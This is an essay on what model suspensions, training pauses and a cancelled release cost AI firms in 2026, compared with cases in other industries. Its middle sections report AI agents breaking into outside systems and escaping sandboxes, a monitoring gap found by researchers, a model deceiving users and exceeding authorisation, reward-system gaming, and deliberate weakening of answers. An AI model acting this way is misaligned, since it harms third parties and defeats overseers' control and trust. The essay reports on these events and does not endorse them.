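Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reported that Anthropic's revenue growth "took a hit in June", largely because of the government's action, and then recovered. He gave no figure for June, but his account is consistent with Anthropic's run rate, which rose by $17 billion between April and May and by only $18 billion over the next two months.

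Any estimate of the missing revenue depends on how much growth was expected without the suspension. Anthropic's run rate grew by about 39% a month from $9 billion at the end of 2025 until May. At that pace, it would have reached about $91 billion in July. If it had instead kept adding its average monthly dollar increase since December, it would have reached about $62 billion, less than it actually did. The most optimistic investors expected more than $80 billion. This range is too wide to tell from the July figure whether the suspension had a lasting effect.

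A narrower estimate uses Fable 5's share of sales, which in July was 11.4% of what businesses in Ramp's sample spent on Anthropic's models. If the model had earned the same share of all Anthropic's revenue during the 19-day suspension, Anthropic would have lost between $280 million and $390 million, depending on whether one uses May's run rate or July's. This assumes every Fable 5 customer stopped spending, but many must have paid for Opus 4.8 instead.

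The estimate could still be too low because Fable 5 would have been a novelty in June, while in July it had to compete with a new OpenAI model. It could also be too high, since the sample for these figures leans towards technology companies, which Ramp thinks use Fable 5 more than other companies do. Even at the upper end, the loss would have been less than a tenth of one month's revenue at July's rate.

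### Price, GPT-5.6 and a lost head start

After Fable 5 returned, its share of business spending on Anthropic's models levelled off at only about 11% by late August, Hammond reported, whereas companies had usually moved to the most powerful model as soon as they could. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship, accounted for 23% of spending on OpenAI's models in July.

Analysts and Anthropic's own investors told Hammond that the main reason was price, and that political uncertainty had become secondary. Ramp put Fable 5's price at roughly $10 per million tokens, about twice that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers' choices among Claude models support this explanation. Opus 4.8 took far more of the spending on Claude in July, and Opus 5, a cheaper model released late that month, had overtaken Fable 5 by the time Hammond wrote. The suspension doesn't explain why customers preferred one Claude model to another a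 month after it ended.

Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, also blamed customer data retention rules, which Hammond's article says the Trump administration imposed. But on the day of the suspension, Anthropic had described a 30-day retention period as its own policy and admitted that it carried "real costs for us with customers". Those customers would have objected to it even without a government order.

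Some customers had other complaints from the launch week. Anthropic disclosed on page 13 of the model's 319-page documentation that Fable 5 would give deliberately weaker answers to requests about developing advanced AI models, without telling the user. Developers were furious. Anthropic apologised within two days and promised to make such restrictions visible, according to AI Central. This happened before the suspension, so some of the distrust users expressed in June was unrelated to it.

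The competition was also unusually weak while Fable 5 was offline. The government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, Sobhan reported, and OpenAI did not release it generally until July. In late June, customers could not buy a model of Fable 5's class from OpenAI. If GPT-5.6 had been on general sale, more customers would probably have left Anthropic, and some would have had no reason to return.

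Anthropic also lost much of its head start to the delay. By 12 July OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, which Willison put in the same class as Fable 5. That was at most 33 days after Fable 5 launched, and Fable 5 was offline for 19 of those days. Counts of customers who left in June don't include those who would otherwise have joined. They may be the suspension's largest loss, but nobody can measure it.

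### The terms on which Fable 5 returned

Schenck (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* that the model was available again worldwide on 1 July. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait longer. Subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it, and Anthropic planned to charge them extra through usage credits from 8 July.

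Fable 5's return annoyed some people who had sympathised with Anthropic. *Quantitative Analysis* tracked posts on Reddit and on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Anger at the government peaked on 12 June, while distrust of Anthropic grew from 14 June and was the stronger theme by 2 July. Users called the new conditions a bait and switch. *Fable's Return and Fallout* also reports complaints that the model now refused basic biology questions and handled some coding tasks less well. People who post are a small and unusually critical group, so their complaints show why some users were unhappy but not how many left.

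Anthropic postponed the switch to credits from 8 July to 12 July, and then to 19 July. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) reports that from 20 July Anthropic included the model in its Max and Team Premium plans permanently, still at half of the usage limits. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro and Team Standard plans had to use credits, and got $100 worth for free.

Willison attributed these concessions to GPT-5.6 Sol, and thought OpenAI was winning users simply because nobody knew how long subscribers would keep Fable 5. That same week, OpenAI temporarily lifted one of its usage limits, and one of its staff announced that it had reached six million active users. Anthropic's original reason for the restriction was a shortage of computing power, unrelated to the government's order. So Anthropic itself was mainly responsible for the uncertainty Willison described in July, although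 customers who had lost the model once had more reason to take it seriously.

### Customers who prepared for the next time

A customer can stay with a supplier after an outage and still plan to depend on it less. *Quantitative Analysis* quotes TrueFoundry warning against relying on a single model from one provider, and the Cloud Security Alliance recommending that companies check export-control risks before buying. Andrew Ng wrote in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* that the events were speeding up efforts by businesses and governments to secure AI that no one else can switch off.

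Ramp's figures show little sign of a rush to multi-model platforms in the first weeks. The share of AI-buying businesses using these platforms rose by about 0.26 percentage points a month between January and June, and by 0.2 points in July. However, large companies take longer than a month to change suppliers, and some may have signed a second contract directly with OpenAI or Google, which the platform figures leave out.

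Ramp (2026) describes AI as a category in which "switching is cheap and loyalty is thin". However, The Information's *Anthropic’s Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* reported that many large companies were staying with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, even though its costs had surged and its rivals had improved. A company may switch individual requests between models easily but still find it hard to replace a tool that its programmers use all day.

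### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Few people can have grown attached to Fable 5 in three days. By contrast, ChatGPT users knew GPT-4o well, as it had been the default for most of them. OpenAI removed it and several other older models from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) found that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest complaint when OpenAI's staff answered questions on Reddit.

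Many users felt they had lost something when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer had relied on GPT-4o through anxiety and depression. A model that scores higher on tests doesn't necessarily replace the old one for someone who relied on it in that way.

OpenAI gave in quickly, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on Sunday 10 August that GPT-4o would return. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported the reversal the next day. Altman announced further changes on Tuesday, according to *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (SiliconANGLE, 2025). VentureBeat reported that GPT-4o was again a default option for all paying users, and that Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again.

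Nobody has published a count of the cancellations. Among businesses, Ramp's *OpenAI growth rebounds following GPT-5 launch* (2025) found that OpenAI's share of paying customers rose by 1.5 points that month, more than any other AI supplier's. The new model evidently attracted more businesses than the old one's removal put off. We can infer little from this about people who used GPT-4o for companionship, because most were private users and OpenAI restored the model within days.

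Together, the GPT-4o and Fable 5 episodes suggest that the cost of withdrawing a model depends heavily on how long people have used it. GPT-4o's users protested loudly even though they had a newer model from the same company. Fable 5's users mostly carried on with Opus 4.8, although it was less capable.

### Italian programmers without ChatGPT

A withdrawal also costs a supplier little if its customers can do without the product. Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT offers a test. The country's data-protection authority blocked the service over privacy concerns from 1 April until late that month. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) studies what happened to programmers' work on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code.

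They compared Italian users with users in Austria, France and Spain, about 36,000 people altogether, on the four working days from 27 to 30 March and the four from 3 to 6 April. The method, called difference-in-differences, uses the other countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (others after − others before)

The researchers recorded whether each person did any productive work on GitHub each day, such as adding code. People did so on about 23% of days. The ban changed the Italian rate by an estimated +0.6 percentage points, with a 95% range from −0.9 to +2.1. So if the ban reduced the number of days on which people did such work, it probably did so by no more than about 4%.

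The effect varied with experience. Less experienced users, those with accounts from 2017 or later, were about 8% more likely to do some work on a given day during the ban, though this result is only weakly significant. Project owners also accepted more of their suggested changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code that took time to find and fix, though they acknowledge it may simply have distracted them. More experienced users showed no clear change in output but closed fewer issues (bug reports and other tasks listed on a project's page).

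*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reached a much more alarming result. It examined the hourly output of about 8,000 professional users and reported that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days, then recovered. The 2024 paper explicitly replaces that version, so the 50% figure should no longer serve as evidence that programmers depended on ChatGPT.

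For customers, Italy's ban on ChatGPT resembled a unilateral shutdown because other AI tools remained available, including GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that used OpenAI's technology. But many Italians probably never stopped using ChatGPT. After the ban, Google searches jumped for virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country, as did the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore regard their estimates as a lower bound on the ban's effects. Nobody could get around the Fable 5 suspension this way, because Anthropic had switched the model off everywhere.

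The programmers had also been using ChatGPT for at most four months, and in April 2023 it answered questions and wrote short pieces of code. By 2026 businesses were using AI far more intensively. In July the top 1% of Ramp's clients spent a median of $7,400 per employee on it. Such companies would have far more work to move if their supplier switched off all its models, and far more reason to pay a competitor the same day.

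## What the 2026 training pauses and a cancelled release cost OpenAI and Anthropic

Customers lost Fable 5 on the evening Anthropic switched it off. When a firm pauses training, customers notice nothing at first because they keep using its finished models. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both halted parts of their training after models under test had got into other organisations' computers. Neither company took a product off sale, but both lost development time, which reduces sales only if it delays a later model.

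### How lost time becomes lost sales

While one model is on sale, an AI laboratory is usually training the next with reinforcement learning (RL), and safety tests follow before release. If a two-week pause in RL delays the next model by two weeks, the only loss to customers is two weeks without that model, which may come months after the pause.

A simple formula gives a rough idea of the cost:

cost of a delay ≈ extra sales per year from the new model × days of delay ÷ 365

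Suppose a firm sells $70 billion a year, roughly what the press reported for OpenAI in September 2026, and a new flagship model would raise its sales by 10%. Each day of delay then costs about $19 million in sales, and 14 days cost about $270 million, or 0.4% of a year's sales. The 10% is probably high, because Fable 5 had about that share of business spending on Anthropic's models in July, and part of that spending would otherwise have gone to other Claude models.

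The formula overstates the damage to profits because running a new model for customers takes a lot of computing power. It can understate the loss if the firm never makes up the time, because every later model is then also two weeks late. A delay may also let a rival release first. It can slow work on the next model too, because laboratories use their own models to build new ones. Many OpenAI employees turn first to its Sol models, the cheaper line below its flagship, for technical work, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

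### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

During a test of hacking skills in July, OpenAI's agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks on its own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models.

OpenAI first stopped the frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let the work resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, to secure the training environments and extend its monitoring. It announced this on 18 August, after the two weeks had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

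OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer because it wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended before training at that scale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the run restarted on 28 August and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. The larger runs were for future versions of Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, so customers would have seen any delay in those versions.

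OpenAI slowed the release of the first version of Astra for a different reason, as the model had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August it announced that Astra might reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety rules, which covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about the delay.

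GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after that announcement. OpenAI had not published a release date, so nobody outside the company can say how late the model was. If the only delay was the full two weeks of the RL pause, the model would otherwise have come out around 20 August.

OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). That estimate excludes the cost of hardware that stood idle.

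Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI built Astra with its largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computing. Leaving 100,000 such chips idle for two weeks would cost about $67 million at an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour. The actual cost of idle chips was probably much lower, because smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued and could use some of them.

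OpenAI's new monitoring also uses computing power, about 20% as much as the monitored models use, by the company's estimate. If computing power were the only limit and all of a training run needed monitoring, a ten-week run would take twelve weeks. In practice the slowdown is smaller, because reinforcement learning also includes the computation that updates the model, which this monitoring doesn't cover.

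Customers bear some of the burden. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that a developer runs through OpenAI's API, the connection for other companies' software, stops. The safeguards would have caused these interruptions even if OpenAI had managed to build them without pausing.

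### The 11-day pause in September

OpenAI stopped training again after only a few weeks of normal running. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted RL and the internal use of its most capable models, and by 25 September the pause was public. The company gave no end date and said only that it would resume once it had better safeguards.

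On 23 October, OpenAI disclosed that it had resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's count of 11 days. By the formula above, again assuming a 10% gain in sales, an 11-day delay would cost about $210 million.

OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents succeeded in several ways, including by exploiting previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and some reached the live internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and that attackers could have used it to run their own code on other people's systems.

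The alternative to the pause was to keep training with those security holes open, and another break-in like the one at Hugging Face could have forced a longer stop. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. However, its monitoring might have caught an escape in time. The company said its test agents had found no route to the internet that was both easy to exploit and hidden from its monitors. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, had separately found a weakness that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had checked the fixes.

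### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its own tests had found that the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). By cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up what observers expected to be a big improvement in its models' ability to work without human help. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, thought the company might otherwise have announced the model at its developer conference the next day.

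On the day of the conference, 29 September, OpenAI did release a new model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it described as almost as intelligent as Astra at a fifth of the price. The next Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a better Astra, depending on which day in October OpenAI had in mind. Assuming the same 10% gain, the delay lost OpenAI between $330 million and $900 million in sales, so the cancellation may have cost more than either training pause.

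The true loss was probably smaller. The formula treats GPT-6.2 Astra as a late release of the cancelled model, but GPT-6.2 Astra may have been due in November anyway, in which case customers missed only an intermediate version. They may also have got a better model than they would have had in October. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI has published no comparable figures for the cancelled model.

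Selling GPT-6.1 Astra could also have been expensive. A business that lets an AI agent work on its accounts or software has to know what the agent did. If customers had discovered that the model misreported its actions, they could have blamed OpenAI much as scientists blamed Meta for Galactica, but OpenAI's customers would have been paying for the product.

### Anthropic's pauses

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems in three cases, through another company's misconfigured test environment. Anthropic paused some of its work, although in February it had dropped a pledge to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them.

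First, Anthropic stopped outside organisations from running cybersecurity tests on unreleased models, because the tests had relied on a single layer of protection. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), these tests had resumed by 31 August under stricter rules. Anthropic also briefly stopped its own internal tests.

Second, it paused the riskier RL environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks while it built a system to detect and block escape attempts. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed closed until staff could check them by hand.

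Anthropic did not estimate the cost of either pause. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, says the RL pause was plausibly much more expensive than the other, though smaller than OpenAI's. That seems right, because pausing tests delays a release only if the tests have to come first, whereas closing some RL environments limits what a model can learn. But training can continue in the other environments, so Anthropic probably lost less time than the length of the pause suggests.

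Anthropic's biggest interruption of the year may have come before any of these incidents. In April, it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month because it was creating them faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and repaired those before using them again. The same month, it began a security drive in which it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

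Yet Anthropic's run rate rose steeply between April and May. Customers in those months were paying for existing products, so the freeze could not have reduced sales much at the time. If Anthropic lost customers because of the missing features, it would have lost them in the summer, when the Fable 5 suspension and OpenAI's new models were also affecting its sales.

The exact time lost is known for only one stop, which was much smaller. In February Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after the model had started to fool the system that gave it rewards, and restarted from a copy saved before the problem arose.

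### Who released models during whose pause

The table lists both companies' main releases. The dates from late September to October come mostly from OpenAI's list of releases, and the November dates come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The remaining dates come from press reports.

| Date (2026) | OpenAI | Anthropic | Training on hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5 returns | – |
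| Late July | – | Opus 5 | OpenAI: some runs, after the Hugging Face attack |
| 1–3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 | Both: a few runs or environments |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Opus 5.5 | OpenAI: RL of its most capable models |
| Late September | GPT-6.1 Sol | Sonnet 5.5 | OpenAI: the same |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | – | – |
| 9 November | – | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | – |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | – | – |

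OpenAI released three models during its 11-day pause. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says the company trained the first two with methods similar to those it used for Astra. OpenAI must have finished, or nearly finished, training them before 20 September. A pause this short can cause no visible gap in releases and may instead delay a model the public has not yet heard of.

The summer pauses probably did not put either company far behind the other, because both slowed their training at about the same time. On 7 September their best models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, were joint first with 53 points on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis that combines several tests. If OpenAI's two-week pause delayed Astra by the full two weeks, OpenAI lost a head start of up to 12 days over Fable 5.1. The loss could have been smaller, because Anthropic's own pause may have delayed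 Fable 5.1.

September is the better test, because OpenAI announced a pause and Anthropic did not. Two days after OpenAI paused, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which scored 58 on the same index, five points ahead of Astra. Sonnet 5.5, a smaller Claude model, scored 56. Anthropic had trained both models before OpenAI's pause, so it would have released them anyway. But the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have closed some of the gap. OpenAI's customers had to wait until 17 November for a stronger Astra, eight weeks after Opus 5.5 came out.

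The pause may also have changed which model came out first in November. If it delayed GPT-6.2 Astra by the full 11 days, the model would otherwise have come out around 6 November, three days before Fable 5.2 instead of eight days after it. Eleven days is the longest delay the pause could have caused, and it may have caused none.

Even a difference this small can affect prices. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens for Fable 5.1 and $8 for Fable 5.2. Eight days later, OpenAI made the same cut with GPT-6.2 Astra. A better Astra released in October could have sold at the old price for a few weeks, although OpenAI might have cut the price anyway. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises the new models partly on their lower cost.

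By then it was hard to say which company was ahead. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks, at about 5% of the estimated cost. IBTimes UK notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine in which another model had replaced it. Both companies also faced competition from Google, which released three Gemini models between 10 and 18 November.

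Meta also delayed a model. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg had cited the delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Meta's shares are publicly traded, so an event study could in principle measure investors' reaction to the delay. But that reaction would be hard to isolate, because Zuckerberg mentioned the delay during a public argument about whether to slow AI development, three days after the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slowdown.

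### Revenue and valuation

The reported revenue figures show no loss, but they are too unreliable to rule one out. Axios reported on 29 September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, a run rate that counts only continuing payments such as subscriptions, was near $70 billion. In mid-August the press had put OpenAI's run rate at just over $40 billion. Growth of about 70% in under seven weeks is hard to believe, especially as that period included a delayed release and the start of a training pause. It is more likely that the two reports counted different things or that one figure was wrong.

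OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at the end of September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters. By 17 November, Bloomberg put the valuation in the new funding round at $1.25 trillion, about 11% lower, and reported that OpenAI had postponed its stock-market listing until 2027.

The pauses may not explain why OpenAI's valuation came in $150 billion below the earlier $1.4 trillion figure. That figure appeared after the September pause was public and a day after the news of the cancelled release, so investors could already have marked OpenAI down for either, unless the talks reflected earlier terms. It was also what OpenAI was asking for, and sellers often get less than they ask. In the meantime, shares in AI companies, including Alphabet, had fallen sharply, and investors were worrying about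 how much business customers would go on spending. Bloomberg gave no reason for the lower valuation or the postponed listing.

### What businesses spent

Businesses' payments are better evidence. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported on 24 August, soon after OpenAI's first pause, that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic among Ramp's clients in the third quarter. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian attributed this to Fable 5's price and data rules and to the appeal of OpenAI's latest products to developers. Those products predated the pause, so OpenAI's gains don't show that the pause cost it nothing.

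Customers should have been able to buy GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Kharazian (2026) found that Ramp's clients spent 2.1% more on OpenAI's tokens that month than in September, and 0.5% more on Anthropic's. Their spending on OpenAI grew faster even though OpenAI had cancelled its best new model and Anthropic had the higher score on Artificial Analysis's index.

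The share of Ramp's clients that paid OpenAI stayed at 40.6%, while Anthropic's rose by 1.1 points to 44.8%. Cancelling the release evidently didn't drive away many customers, though it may have put off some new ones. The share paying SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, grew fastest, rising by 2.2 points to 6.3%. Kharazian expects SpaceXAI to put pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices.

Ramp's weekly figures look worse for OpenAI, whose share of token spending fell by 9.0 points in the four weeks to 23 October. The weekly and monthly figures can both be right, since the weekly ones compare two single weeks and the monthly ones compare whole months across a wider group of clients. OpenAI's average price per token also fell sharply during those four weeks, when it began selling GPT-6.1 Sol at a fifth of Astra's price. Customers who switched from Astra to Sol paid less for similar work, which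 alone could have cut OpenAI's share of spending.

The cancellation may have encouraged that switch, because customers had less reason to pay five times Sol's price without a better Astra. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October, some of the demanding work might have stayed on Astra. Ramp's figures can't show how much, because nobody knows how customers would have rated the new model.

### Why a cost might appear only later

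A loss from the autumn could still appear in later figures. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses bring in 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. These customers spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI and have built much of their work around it. They are unlikely to switch suppliers just because one model is a month late, but they may compare suppliers when a contract comes up for renewal. A company that tested Opus 5.5 in October might sign with Anthropic the following spring, and would count as an OpenAI customer until then.

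A delayed model is also hard to detect in monthly spending. If GPT-6.1 Astra had come out in mid-October and raised spending on OpenAI's tokens by 5% from that day, OpenAI's growth for the month would have been about 4.6% instead of 2.1%. An analyst who saw only the 2.1% would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing, especially since Ramp's clients increased their total AI spending by just 1.65% that month.

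The delay to OpenAI's largest RL run is even harder to trace. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August and has said only that it was for a future version of Astra. The run may have contributed to GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out 81 days after the restart, or to a model due in 2027, in which case customers have not yet felt the delay.

The cost of future pauses may be easier to estimate. Bloomberg reported in November that Anthropic was days away from listing its shares. Once they trade, researchers will be able to run event studies of its pauses, though separating the effect of a pause from the effect of its cause will be as hard as it was with Gemini.

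## What complete withdrawals cost in robotaxis, aircraft and medicines

OpenAI and Anthropic kept selling AI models throughout their training pauses, but companies in other industries have had to stop selling their main product, some for more than a year. The case closest to AI is Cruise, the robotaxi company of General Motors (GM), because its product was an AI system. Cruise stopped its service in October 2023 and never resumed it. Boeing couldn't deliver its best-selling aircraft for 20 months but kept most of its customers. Johnson & Johnson won back most buyers of its painkiller Tylenol within a year of a mass poisoning.

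### How Cruise came to a full stop

GM bought Cruise in 2016 for $1 billion, when it had fewer than 50 employees. Cruise was the first company to run a paid robotaxi service in San Francisco and at one point employed 4,000 people (Mathews, 2024, *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*). In August 2023 California's utilities regulator allowed Cruise and its competitor, Alphabet's Waymo, to charge for driverless rides anywhere in the city at any hour.

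On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi's software mistook this for a side impact, so instead of making an emergency stop, the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Three weeks later, on 24 October, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test cars without a driver. According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), it did so because the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV told Cruise what it had to do to get the permits back but set no date.

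The order applied to one state and still let Cruise test there with a safety driver. But Cruise voluntarily stopped all its driving nationwide, including cars with a human at the wheel. Waymo kept its cars on the road, so Cruise's pause was closer to a unilateral shutdown than anything the AI laboratories have done.

### Waymo's growth in the meantime

The figures below are rough counts of weekly rides that Waymo announces from time to time. The first covers all rides by the public, some of them free, and the others cover only paid rides.

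| Date | Waymo's rides per week | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | over 10,000 | In service |
| May 2024 | over 50,000 | Test drives with safety drivers |
| August 2024 | over 100,000 | Plans to offer rides through Uber in 2025 |
| October 2024 | over 150,000 | Still no public service |
| December 2024 | – | GM ends its robotaxi funding |

Few of Waymo's extra rides can have come from Cruise's former passengers. Even if Cruise had carried as many people as Waymo in the spring of 2023, and all of them had switched, they would have accounted for about 10,000 of the 140,000 rides a week that Waymo added. Waymo also kept a waiting list in San Francisco until June 2024, so for eight months many former Cruise passengers couldn't simply switch to Waymo and took ordinary taxis or Ubers with drivers instead.

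Cruise mainly lost time. While its service was paused, Waymo gained experience, opened in Los Angeles and announced further cities. By the end of 2024, Waymo's service was about 15 times as large as when Cruise had competed with it.

### Whether the stop killed Cruise

General Motors' *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* (2024) attributes the company's withdrawal on 10 December to the time and money needed to expand the business and to an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market", and doesn't mention the accident. GM had reason to blame the market rather than its own failures, but the two explanations overlap. Cruise's only major competitor was Waymo, and the market became so much more competitive partly because Cruise was absent from it.

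Cruise probably did not close because of the accident alone. Waymo's cars had accidents too. In February 2024 Waymo recalled the software of more than 400 vehicles after two of them hit the same towed truck, but it continued to carry passengers. Cruise updated its software in November 2023, a month after the accident.

Cruise's dealings with regulators did far more to prolong the stop. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. At those meetings Cruise played or tried to play a video of the accident but did not mention the dragging aloud. Poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video properly. The lawyers found no proof of intent to mislead, but they called the DMV's suspension the direct result of a "self-inflicted wound". Cruise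 later admitted to giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay $500,000, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office).

Cruise reportedly paid the pedestrian $8 million to $12 million, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. That payment and the fine together came to less than 1% of the $1.3 billion that Cruise cost GM in 2024. Cruise had already dismissed 24% of its workforce, as Carscoops reported, and nearly all its top managers had left. But it still employed thousands of engineers and other staff while it had almost no revenue.

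But Cruise also lost money when its cars were running. GM reported a loss of about $2.7 billion on Cruise in 2023, when it was in service for most of the year, and has spent more than $10 billion on the company since buying it. Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a woman in Arizona, but Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint self-driving company, Argo AI, in October 2022 without any comparable accident or suspension. GM might therefore have given up on robotaxis at some point anyway.

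The stop probably triggered GM's exit, but the underlying reason was likely the expense of the business. GM put another $850 million into Cruise in June 2024 but gave up six months later, when returning to the road would have meant years of further losses against a much larger competitor. If Cruise had told regulators everything on 3 October, it might have been back on the road within months, and GM would have faced an easier decision.

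### Boeing's 737 MAX

Two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The US regulator grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to fly again 616 days later, on 18 November 2020, though some countries waited longer to clear it.

Boeing couldn't deliver the aircraft during that time, though it went on building them until January 2020 and parked hundreds of them. The first estimates of the cost were much too low. Econlife (2019) gave a total of about $8 billion, including $4.9 billion in discounts for customers. In January 2020, with ten months of the grounding still to come, Boeing's own estimate was $18.6 billion:

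| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Compensation and discounts for airlines | $8.3 billion |
| Higher cost of building the aircraft, mostly from slower production | $6.3 billion |
| Production costs during the shutdown and restart of the factory | $4.0 billion |

That was about 18% of Boeing's revenue for 2018. The figure excludes interest on the money Boeing borrowed, much of its later legal costs and the profit on lost orders. It also combines the costs of the faulty design and the grounding. If the MAX had kept flying with the fault, a third crash could have cost Boeing far more.

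Airlines were slow to leave. The companies' delivery figures show why:

| Year | Boeing 737 | Airbus A320 family |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 580 | 626 |
| 2019 | 127 | 642 |
| 2020 | 43 | 446 |
| 2021 | 263 | 483 |

In 2019 Boeing delivered 453 fewer 737s than the year before, while Airbus delivered only 16 more of its rival A320 family. Airbus already had orders for about 6,000 A320-family aircraft, more than nine years of production at the 2019 rate, so an airline that left Boeing would have faced a long wait. Some airlines, such as Southwest and Ryanair, had also built their pilot training and maintenance around the 737. A few customers did leave, including the Saudi airline Flyadeal, which switched to Airbus in July 2019. Around the same time, while the 737 MAX was grounded, British Airways' owner IAG signed a letter of intent to buy 200 of them, presumably at a low price.

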